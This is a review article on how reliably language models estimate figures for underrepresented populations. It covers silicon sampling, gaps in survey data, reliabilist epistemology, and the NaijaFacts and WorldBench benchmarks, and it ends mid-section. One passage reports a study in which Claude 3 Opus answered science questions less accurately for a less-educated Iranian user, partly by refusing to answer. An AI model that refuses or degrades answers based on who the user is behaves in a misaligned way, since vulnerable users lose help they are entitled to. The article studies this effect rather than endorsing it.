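# Fairness and reliability of language-model estimates for underrepresented populations

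## What is being estimated, and who is underrepresented

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce population estimates, which are figures about groups of people, such as a country's fertility rate, its average life satisfaction, or the share of a group that would agree with a survey statement. Researchers score these estimates against a survey result or official statistic, called the ground truth, which has errors of its own. A method's reliability is how often its estimates are right, or how close they come, for a stated population and question.

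Suppose someone asks a model how many children the average woman has, first in Norway and then in Chad. Both answers give a number with one decimal, a year, and perhaps a sentence about the trend. Their wording doesn't show that Norway registers nearly every birth, while the figure for Chad is based largely on household surveys taken years apart, with modelling to fill the gaps.

*Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) describes how a model learns from a vast body of text, typically taken from public websites. Developers split the text into words and pieces of words, then adjust the model's parameters until it predicts well what comes next. They often train the model further using people's ratings of its answers. This training rewards a likely continuation, whether or not anyone carefully measured the numbers in it.

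### Three kinds of estimate

A recalled statistic is a published number that the model reproduces from its training text. For example, researchers have tested language models on official figures for Nigeria. The model may never have learned the number, or may have learned an older one, but a reader can look up the correct published figure.

An inferred group average is an estimate that a model makes when it has no published figure to repeat, such as how much rural women in Chad trust the police on average. The model has to base the estimate on what it has learned about Chad, rural women, and trust in the police elsewhere. Checking the estimate requires a survey, and often none exists.

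In silicon sampling, a language model answers a questionnaire as a series of simulated people with given characteristics, and the researcher combines the answers into an estimate. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, short backstories drawn from a long-running American election survey, and found that its answers to a set of political questions correlated with one another much as human answers do. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, applied the method to 30 European countries. For each of 685 real respondents per country, Wang turned 20 facts, such as age, schooling, income and politics, into a paragraph and had a language model answer 42 survey questions as that person. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to predict individuals' well-being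 in 64 countries.

A "digital twin" is a more detailed kind of simulated individual, built from a real person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a public dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched their originals on 72% of the questions held back for testing, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the dataset's creators looked for.

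In practice, silicon sampling can yield little more than an average the model has inferred. When Wang described respondents to Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct using only three demographic facts, the simulated country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no match). Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Adding more detail to the profiles did not consistently improve the results, and the model's answers for individual people remained nearly useless. In effect, the model repeated one assumption per country across thousands of simulated Europeans. Wang repeated the country-name test on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are small open models from 2024, and larger models may make better use of a profile. The result is still a reason not to treat a large simulated sample as a large amount of evidence.

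### Four ways to be underrepresented

An underrepresented population is a group that appears little in the text language models learn from, in the surveys that could be used to check the models, or in both. The term can also describe a group that is underrepresented in the tests researchers run or among the people who build the models.

Scarcity in training text most directly affects what a model knows. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's expected effect on a model's parameters during training is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Updates from more common material then tend to overwrite what little the model learned about a rare fact. The model can also often lower its training error on a rare fact by predicting a common, generic continuation instead of the true one. The software that cuts text into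 pieces breaks words from many African languages into long strings of fragments, which makes the words harder to learn. In one test included in the review, models ranked American holidays accurately but did substantially worse on holidays in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

Surveys and censuses can also have too little data on a group inside a rich country. Simmons and Hare call this the sparse cell problem. A survey of 1,000 people, divided by two sexes, four age bands, five regions and three levels of schooling, has 120 cells with about eight people in each. Low response rates make the problem worse. Telephone surveys in the United States now routinely reach fewer than one in ten of the people they call.

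A population can also be missing from the tests used to evaluate models. Most evaluations of silicon sampling centre on the United States, as Wang points out, and the main earlier European one covered only one country and one outcome. If no test includes a group, the model's accuracy for that group is unknown, though it might be good.

Finally, a group may be underrepresented among the people who build models, including those whose ratings guide later training. Badhe and colleagues report that models trained on human feedback shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. That finding concerns opinions, so it does not settle whether a more varied workforce would make a model's estimate of a fertility rate more accurate.

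A group can be underrepresented in one of these senses but not in another, and plentiful data about a group does not guarantee good estimates of it. Republicans appear in a great deal of American text and take part in every national poll, but Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found surveys of digital twins especially error-prone for Republicans and for Black adults.

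How reliably a model describes a population is also a separate question from how reliably it answers users who belong to that population. A student in Iran may get a worse answer to a chemistry question than a student in Ohio. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models from early 2024 for such an effect by placing a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On science exam questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.6% with no biography, 91.7% when the user was an American with little education, and 69.3% when the user was an Iranian with little education. Some of the loss came from refusals to answer. GPT-4 showed no significant drop in this comparison, while Llama 3-8B did much worse with any biography, including that of a well-educated American. With another set of biographies,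 all three models lost accuracy on the science questions when the user had little education, with GPT-4 losing two to three points and Llama 3-8B losing 12 to 15. A clear penalty for coming from Iran appeared mainly in Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three. The questions covered science and common misconceptions, so the study doesn't show whether the same users would also get worse population estimates.

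### Measuring the error

Suppose surveys measure average life satisfaction in four countries on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model estimates the same averages. The second column below shows the survey results and the third shows the model's estimates. All the numbers are invented.

| Country | Ground truth | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
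| D | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs: (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 1. Bias is the average with the signs kept, (2 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = +0.75, so the model places these countries too high on average.

Correlation measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true figures along a straight line. Here it is exactly 1, the highest possible value, because every estimate equals 3.5 plus half the true figure. A researcher who reported only the correlation would call this model perfect, even though its estimate for country A is two points too high.

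Compression means that estimates vary less than the real values. The true figures span 5 points and the estimates 2.5, so the model has halved the differences between countries. The measure of bias can also be zero when estimates are compressed. Subtracting 0.75 from every estimate would reduce the bias to zero, but the estimate for country A would still be 1.25 points too high and the one for country D 1.25 points too low.

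Models can also err in the opposite direction. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), another part of the Pew report, finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A model can make both errors at once if it makes the members of each group too alike and the groups too different from each other.

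### Where the surveys are missing

Language-model estimates add little where a good recent survey exists, so they attract most interest for people whom surveys reach rarely or at great expense. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body of American pollsters, warns that some researchers will probably accept more error as simulated answers become cheaper than real ones (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). It also thinks simulated answers will probably be less accurate for populations that cost more to reach. This prediction about accuracy is a judgement, not a measurement, but it follows from how models learn, because groups that surveys seldom reach often leave little text behind as well.

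The supply of real data has meanwhile become less secure. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are household surveys on births, deaths, health and living conditions. According to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a UK parliamentary committee, more than 450 have been carried out in over 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the DHS supplied 16% of the data on under-five deaths and 10% of the data on fertility in the United Nations' 2024 population estimates. For the least developed countries, the shares were 57% and 24%, and in some countries 80% to 90% of all the input came from the DHS.

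The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program. Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that early in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract, which was worth $236.8 million and meant to run until 2029, and that this halted more than two dozen surveys in progress. The DHS Program says USAID support ended in February 2025.

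The programme has survived in a smaller form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave $39 million, which lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Abdel Ghany writes that this money pays to keep the archive open and complete interrupted work in fewer than 15 priority countries; other donors and some host governments pay for further surveys. In May 2026, according to PRB, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had come out within six months, but an official at the contractor running the programme warned that funding was slowing. The programme has paused the revision of its core questionnaire and stopped much of its training and technical support for national statistics offices. A United Nations task force plans to propose long-term arrangements in March 2027.

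When a country misses its survey, planners go without the figure and researchers have no ground truth to check a model's estimate against. The DHS Program now offers an AI assistant that avoids part of this problem by answering questions in plain language from the survey data and giving the source, but it cannot report what no survey has measured.

### Who uses simulated respondents

Most current uses are commercial or political, and the best-documented ones are American. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages election polls, names several companies in its statement *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). Aaru sells simulated political research. Qualtrics, a large survey firm, lets clients combine human and simulated panels on one platform, and Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems that predict human behaviour. Campaigns are another market. For *Here Come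 the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups of simulated voters.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data and polling averages with the actual votes in 14 US Senate races in the November 2026 midterms. The simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. (The measure is root mean squared error, which resembles mean absolute error but gives large misses extra weight.) Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Even at face value, the gap is modest, and it comes from one of the most heavily polled electorates in the world, so it is a poor guide to places with few polls.

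Rothschild and colleagues rank three uses of simulated respondents in survey research by risk. The safest is testing a draft questionnaire on them to find broken questions, since real people still supply the data. Using them to fill in missing answers is riskier, especially for groups that are sparse or absent in the human sample. Replacing human respondents altogether is the riskiest, and some vendors already sell "samples" of this kind. The task force's views are not those of AAPOR's council.

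AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. The amended code defines research participants as human beings and reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come primarily from people. It requires researchers who include AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion to identify those cases and describe how they produced them. It leaves recommendations on best practice to separate documents.

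## Why reliability has to be judged population by population

Disclosure rules such as AAPOR's let readers see that a figure came from a language model. To judge whether to believe the figure, readers also need to know how often the model gets similar figures right, which depends on what counts as similar. An estimate of average life satisfaction in Ethiopia can be grouped with other estimates about happiness, about African countries or about Ethiopia, and the model's success rate can differ between these groups.

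### Reliability belongs to a method

A single estimate can be right or wrong, but only something repeatable, such as a particular model answering questions of a particular kind, can have a success rate. This idea is central to process reliabilism, a philosophical theory of when beliefs are justified. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process behind it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight and memory are usually reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not, even when they happen to produce a true belief.

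On this view, justification comes in degrees. Goldman compares a glimpse of a distant mountain goat with a good look at one from 30 yards. Both may lead to a true belief, but the close look justifies the belief better, because close looks mislead people less often. In the same way, a random or varied sample justifies a belief about a population better than a sample from one narrow part of it. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a process must be, and a reliable process can still produce some false beliefs. For numerical estimates, "true" has to be replaced with a standard such as "within 0.3 children of the survey figure".

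Memory and reasoning start from earlier beliefs, so Goldman asks only that they be conditionally reliable, meaning they mostly lead to true beliefs when they start from true ones. Similarly, a language model that is good at combining what it has learned may give accurate figures for France and still give a bad one for Chad, because it learned little about Chad or learned something outdated.

Durán (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in *Beyond transparency*, under the name computational reliabilism. People can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without tracing its inner workings, provided the algorithm produces true outputs most of the time. Evidence that it does comes from technical tests, the scientific practice around the algorithm, and how communities of experts and users judge it. A high test score isn't enough on its own. Durán discusses a neural network from 2016 that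 sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. Its builders had no good grounds for thinking that a face shows whether someone is a criminal, so in Durán's view they weren't justified in believing its outputs.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a later paper in the same tradition, defines reliability relative to a stated task. A reliable system gives its user reasons to act on its outputs, but these reasons are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. For example, evidence that a model does badly on countries like Ethiopia could overturn them.

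### The generality problem

If reliability belongs to a kind of process, anyone judging it has to say which kind. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She is using her eyesight, classifying a tree by its leaves, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). All three descriptions fit the same event, but people do these things with very different success. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism has no implications for Smith's belief until reliabilists say which description counts. Reliabilists also can't choose the description case by case to get the answer they want, because that would be like explaining the result of a horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won.

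"Asking this model about happiness" and "asking this model about happiness in Ethiopia" can likewise describe the same act. Narrowing the description further doesn't always help because, as Goldman saw, a description that fits only one event gives a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

Some philosophers answer that ordinary speech picks out the right description. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes an experiment in which the philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Other participants rated how reliable the characters' methods were, and their ratings closely matched separate ratings of how justified the beliefs were. But ordinary speech is a poor guide for language models, because most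 people would probably say "she asked the AI" whether the question was about Norway or Chad.

Jack Lyons instead draws on cognitive science, defining a process by its algorithm and the conditions that systematically affect how the mind carries it out, such as lighting in the case of vision. But Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that factors which lower an AI system's accuracy usually don't change how its user processes the answer. A person reads a model's figure for Chad just as they read the one for Norway, so Lyons's approach puts both in the same category, even if the model was trained on much less text about Chad.

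James Beebe would divide a process wherever a factor makes a statistical difference to its success. Critics reply that this division would continue until each category contained only right answers or only wrong ones. Buijsman gives the example of someone who adds two numbers instead of multiplying them. This method gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it counts as perfectly reliable in a category that contains only that problem.

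Another response is that everyone faces this problem and manages anyway. *Reliabilist Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised 2021) describes Goldman's later example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend can call her technique reliable without being able to specify it. That seems right, but the friend has watched her take those shots. Someone who had seen her shoot only from near the basket would know much less about her chances from the halfway line.

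Buijsman's own solution fits population estimates best. He keeps the broad description of the process, "believing what this system outputs", but measures its reliability only over similar inputs and over answers with similar content. One of his examples is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group on which it did worst. A user can therefore be justified in believing its output for a white man's face but not for a face from that group. Buijsman adds that the set of similar cases has to be reasonably large and must not be chosen to fit the cases the system got right.

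Conee and Feldman concluded that reliabilism looks hopeless as a theory of justification. A person deciding whether to use an estimate only needs to predict whether the next answer will be close. For that purpose, a description of the process that produces the estimate should include features that plausibly affect accuracy, such as the country, topic and year, and leave out irrelevant ones, such as the day of the week. The user must also be able to apply the description before knowing the right answer. It should also include the model version, because a new version is a new process with its own success rate.

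### What an overall score hides

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model correctly answers 95% of the 900 questions about well-covered countries and 40% of the 100 questions about other countries.

| Countries | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Others | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 89.5% |

A user who relies on the overall 89.5% when asking about a country in the smaller group expects about nine right answers in ten but gets four. The overall score is compatible with any result for that group. The model would still have scored 89.5% if it had failed all 100 of those questions and got 895 of the other 900 right, or if it had answered all 100 correctly and got 795 of the other 900 right.

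The overall score also depends on how many questions of each kind the test's designers included. With 500 of each, the same model would score 67.5%.

Reporting results by group reveals differences that an overall average can hide, but it leaves less evidence for each figure. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 30% to 50%. If those questions cover 20 countries with five questions each, and the model answers four of the five correctly for one country, the interval for that country is about 28% to 99%. An evaluator can group similar countries to get a steadier figure, but this assumes that the model does about equally well on all of them.

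### From tested to untested populations

For many populations researchers have no results to break down, and users fall back on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The model's estimates are accurate for the populations where someone has checked them.
2. The unchecked populations are similar to the checked ones in the respects that make estimates accurate.
3. So the model's estimates are accurate for the unchecked populations too.

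The opening claim may be true on average but hold for only some of the checked populations, as in the invented test above. The assumption that unchecked populations are similar to the checked ones is weaker still. Rich countries with strong universities and statistical offices run more surveys, and their people also write more of the text that models learn from. The populations that researchers can check are therefore mostly the ones on which a model should do best. This is the same problem as Goldman's narrow sample, and checking more countries of the same sort would not make the sample more varied.

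Surveys can affect the test more directly, because published results can end up in a model's training text. A test on the surveyed country may then measure recall, while estimates for a country without a survey depend on inference. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) makes a similar point about the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence is well supported when the number comes from a calibrated instrument, because repeated measurements and the instrument's records can expose a mistake. It is poorly supported when a model wrote it because such numbers are common in that kind of text.

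Machine learning in general has the same weakness. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models are often impressively accurate under training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in real use.

However, some countries that appear little in online text are still surveyed, many of them by the Demographic and Health Surveys. Researchers who test a model on a new survey like these, published after the model's training ended, learn much more about untested countries than they would from another test on Germany. They can also check whether accuracy falls steadily as the amount of text about a country shrinks. If it does, a sensible forecast of accuracy in an untested country would extend that trend instead of using the average. Such tests exist mainly for health and fertility, and a model that estimates those well may not estimate trust in the police well.

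### When relationships hold across countries

The best reply on behalf of the usual argument is that some relationships hold across countries, so knowledge of one population can support an estimate for another. Social scientists call this the question of external validity. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave it a mathematical treatment in *External Validity* (2014). They draw a diagram of what causes what, mark where two populations may differ, and work out whether a result from one can be "transported" to the other. They deal mainly with the effects of treatments and policies, but a simple version applies to averages:

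average in the new country = sum over groups of (average for the group in the studied country × the group's share in the new country)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that women with secondary schooling in the studied country have 2.5 children on average and women without it have 5. If half the women have secondary schooling, the overall average is 3.75. Applying the same two averages to an unsurveyed country where only 20% of women have secondary schooling gives an estimate of 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5. This reasoning is sound if schooling accounts for the whole difference between the countries. If women without secondary schooling in the new country actually have 6 children on average, the true overall average is 5.3 and the estimate is 0.8 too low.

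In *From Local to Global* (2021), Rajeev Dehejia, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Cyrus Samii used census data from around the world to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times. It concerns parents who are more likely to have a third child because their first two are the same sex. When the researchers predicted the size of such effects in new settings, information about the country reduced their errors more than information about individuals did. Similarly, Wang found that naming the country improved a small model's estimates of European attitudes far more than adding personal details did.

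So it is possible to estimate something about an unsurveyed population. But the formula needs real data on the new country, here the share of women with secondary schooling, and a reason to think that the averages within groups also hold there. If an analyst sets out both, others can check them. A language model's figure alone doesn't show which relationship it is based on, if any, or where the shares came from. The reply therefore supports careful extrapolation more than trust in the model, although a model could help with the extrapolation.

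### Checking against missing or poor figures

Nobody can calculate a model's error without ground truth, and ground truth is often missing for the populations where an audit would be most useful.

A model's own answers cannot independently confirm its estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver named Roxanne who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such notes she concludes that the gauge is accurate, without ever checking the tank. Someone who asks a model the same question ten times and takes the agreement as confirmation makes a similar mistake. Asking a different model helps only a little if both learned from the same text. Reynolds predicts that checking answers against each other should help most where the problem is incoherence, while looking up records should help where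 the model lacks a record. A population without a survey may have no record to look up.

Even where official figures exist, they may be poor. Morten Jerven's *Poor Numbers* (2013) shows how weak the data behind many African economic statistics are. In 2010 Ghana's statisticians updated how they calculated national income, and the figure rose by about 60%. This change alone moved the country from the low-income to the lower-middle-income category. A year earlier, a model whose estimate was close to the new figure would have scored badly against the official one.

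Surveys also miss some populations. The World Values Survey, which many researchers use to test models on attitudes, interviews adults in private households. It leaves out people who live in refugee camps, prisons or on the street, and it has never covered some countries, such as Chad. Simmons and Hare point out that, in rich countries too, results lean towards the groups that answer surveys more often. They consider this especially harmful when willingness to answer is correlated with something pollsters can't observe, such as a preference for Republican candidates, but think it is still a problem for traits pollsters can observe, such as age or race.

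Poor ground truth can make a model look worse than it is. If its errors are unrelated to those in the official figures, and the official errors average out to zero, then

(typical measured gap)² = (typical model error)² + (typical official error)²

where "typical" means the root mean square. Let the model's typical error be 0.5 points in two regions, and the typical error of the surveys 0.1 in one and 0.8 in the other. The measured gaps come to about 0.51 and 0.94. The model appears almost twice as inaccurate in the region with weaker surveys, though it is equally accurate in both.

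An error in an official figure can make a model look less accurate than it is, or more accurate. If the true fertility rate is 5.0 but the official figure is 4.2, a model that has learned the official figure will have a measured error of zero and a real error of 0.8. A model is likely to look too accurate wherever it repeats published statistics. Evaluators can reduce both problems by reporting the age, method and margin of error of each official figure next to the model's score, and by comparing the model with a second, independent source where there is one.

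### Reliable enough compared with what?

For a poorly measured population, the alternative to a language model's estimate is usually something weaker than a good survey, such as a ten-year-old survey or census, a recent figure from a neighbouring country, or a general idea of how countries differ. The table compares a model with each of these, using invented average errors for fertility rates in countries where new surveys have since measured those rates. The model's mean absolute error in this example is 0.4 children per woman.

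| Alternative | Its mean absolute error | Share of that error the model removes |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all countries | 1.2 | 67% |
| A ten-year-old survey | 0.5 | 20% |
| A neighbouring country's recent figure | 0.3 | −33% |

The last column is 1 minus the model's error divided by the alternative's error, so a negative number means that the model does worse. The model would look impressive if it were compared only with the world average, but a planner who has a neighbour's figure would do better to ignore the model. For groups within a country, pollsters already have a stronger alternative in multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates opinion in small groups partly by using data from similar ones, then weights the groups by their size in the population. Simmons and Hare call it the state of the art, so a model that estimates opinion in small groups should have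 to beat it.

Language models can compare better with the alternatives in places where the models are less accurate. An estimate with an average error of 0.4 is no use in Norway, which registers its births, but it might improve on everything else available in a country whose last survey is 15 years old. This is the best argument for using models where data are scarce, but it depends on knowing the model's error there. The error in an old survey is easier to judge because the survey has a date and a documented method, so a demographer can ask what has changed since and adjust for it.

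Even the best available estimate may be too unreliable for the decision it has to support. A health ministry ordering vaccines for newborns can buy a reserve if its estimate of births may be 10% off, but it can't tell how large a reserve it needs if the error might be 10% or 50% and nobody has been able to check which.

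## Which official statistics models can recall

The strongest models of 2026 get at least two-thirds of a set of American and British official figures right, but fewer than a third of the matching figures for Nigeria. This gap appears even though published statistics should be the easiest population estimates for a model to get right, since the correct figures are already public. The leading explanation is that models recall a fact better the more often it appears in their training text.

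### Why common facts are easier to recall

Training strengthens a fact in proportion to how often it occurs, as Badhe and colleagues describe. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, turned this idea into a formula that also takes account of a model's size:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

They used it to predict how well models recall scholarly references, such as journal articles and books.

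| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| quality | Score for the references a model gives on a topic, from 0 to 1 | |
| P | Number of parameters in the model, in billions | |
| S | Number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the training text covers it | |
| α | Weight given to the model's size | 1.48 |
| β | Weight given to the amount of literature | 0.46 |
| γ | Constant that sets the starting level | −5.19 |
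| σ | Logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1 | |

Because the formula uses logarithms, multiplying an input by a given factor always changes the sum inside the brackets by the same amount. A tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic lowers the sum by 0.46, and making the model about twice as large makes up for that. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). With 405 billion parameters, the predictions rise to 0.81 and 0.35.

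Smith and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of signal and interference. A fact corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal space. Models learn more facts than this space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When a model retrieves one fact, the overlapping facts interfere.

Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. The fact's own signal grows with the number of times it appeared in training. Recall succeeds when

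signal strength > 1/√N

Suppose a common fact has a signal strength of 0.02 and a rare one 0.005. A model with 10,000 dimensions can recall only the common fact, while one with a million dimensions can recall both because it has less interference. More text about a fact also helps, because it strengthens the fact's signal.

Within a topic, a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. In the catalogue of research that Smith and colleagues used, the frequency of the k-th most common concept is roughly proportional to 1/k^1.23. A model should therefore recall the facts on a topic down to some rank and miss the rest. If signal strength, usable dimensions and frequency all follow power laws, the share of facts recalled is proportional to P^a × S^b for some constants a and b. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum in the formula, and the logistic function, which the researchers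 chose for convenience, keeps the score between 0 and 1. They could not check the three power laws separately, and their data fit this explanation but would also fit others.

### How well the formula fits

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with 8.6 million works, down to rural school dropout. Software checked the title, authors, year, publisher and identifier of 8,913 references, and a language model judged whether each was relevant. Matthew Smith co-founded the company that makes the software. His co-authors compared its ratings with those of human reviewers and found that they agreed on 94%.

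The researchers fitted the formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and it accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the amount of literature adds 18 percentage points. In 37 of the full set of 38 models, scores tended to rise with the number of works on a topic. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

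Much of the variation remains unexplained. Models of the same size but with different training differed by as much as 0.23. The study is also correlational, because the researchers could not change how often a topic appeared in training.

Making models larger would be an expensive way to fix the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a rarer topic. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded constants in the table give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of model sizes they tested.

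Recall of references is only an analogy for recall of facts about populations. A country's fertility rate varies by year and source, unlike a book's title. A model can also approximate an unknown fertility rate by reasoning from neighbouring countries, but it can't work out the title of an unknown paper. Smith and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their formula holds for numerical facts. The formula gives a reason to expect worse recall for countries that people write about less, but its constants can't predict a model's accuracy on Chad's birth rate.

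### Nigerian statistics in five languages

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recall official statistics. A model may get a question about Nigeria wrong because it never learned the figure or because it handles the language of the question badly. The test separates these causes by varying the country and the language independently.

Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, mostly about population and health, and translated them into English. The team then adapted the questions to the United Kingdom and the United States and found the answers in official sources. Each model answered the 100 questions in all five languages for all three countries, giving 1,500 answers.

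The eight models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 235B, Mistral Large 3, and two small models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1. Claude Opus 5 also marked the answers as right or wrong, allowing for rounding and differences in wording. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all eight models.

| Language of the question | US | UK | Nigeria |
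|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

Weak language skills can't explain the gap of about 30 points in the English row, because every question in that row is in English. Switching from English to Yoruba lowers the score on Nigeria by another 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the larger problem.

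They also repeated the Nigerian questions in each local language but asked for answers in English. Accuracy changed by less than two points in every language. It should have risen if the models could recall the figures but had trouble writing them in the local language, so the test rules out that explanation. A model could still have misinterpreted a question in Yoruba.

The 9-point drop understates the effect of language. In Yoruba, the models are only 56% as accurate on Nigeria as they are in English, about the same ratio as for the UK (56%) and the US (53%). The drop in points is smaller for Nigeria because the models' English accuracy was already lower there. Someone who asks about Nigeria in Yoruba therefore gets less accurate answers because of both the country and the language.

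In the strongest models, the gap between countries is much larger than the gap between languages. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones in English. Claude Opus 5 scored 24% on the Nigerian questions in Yoruba. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. The three strongest models did roughly twice as well on the Nigerian questions in English as the two small adapted ones, which scored 15% and 11%, although Afolabi and colleagues say that scale doesn't help.

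Training a model on a language doesn't necessarily teach it facts about the people who speak it. N-ATLaS had about 200,000 training examples each in Igbo and Hausa, yet it scored 6% in Igbo and 12% in Hausa. The models did not clearly favour their developers' home country. The three American frontier models scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the US than on the UK.

### Statistics across Africa

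Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, asking Claude Opus 5 questions in English. They wrote between 118 and 125 questions per country, 6,689 in total. The model correctly answered 96% of the questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about statistics. A test covering only capitals, leaders and landmarks would have overstated the model's knowledge of Africa.

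Overall accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36%. These figures include the easy questions on culture and politics. With about 125 questions per country, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the ranking of countries in the middle is unreliable. Wealth doesn't explain the order well. The model scored 29.4% on Seychelles, one of Africa's richest countries, and 45.6% on Burundi, one of the poorest.

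The original 100 questions cover a narrow range of material. The answers to 81 of the Nigerian ones come from a single report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, so a model that had learned a few of its tables could score very well without knowing much else about Nigeria. Another 11 questions are about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for. The models averaged 60% on these across all five languages, which implies an average of about 10% on the other 89.

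Some of the matched questions may also be easier to answer for rich countries. Eight British answers and nine American ones come from international monitoring of water and sanitation. Nearly everyone in both countries has basic services, so a model could do well on these questions by guessing a figure close to 100%. This could explain some of the 30-point gap, but hardly all of it.

The right-or-wrong marking also ignores near misses. If a survey puts the fertility rate at 4.8 children per woman, an answer of 4.6 and an answer of 9 both count as wrong, although a planner could probably use 4.6. A score of 26% therefore doesn't show whether the other answers were slightly off or useless.

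### How far off the figures are

An earlier study measured the size of the errors. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and maternal mortality, for about 200 countries. For an estimate a and an official figure b, they calculated

absolute relative error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

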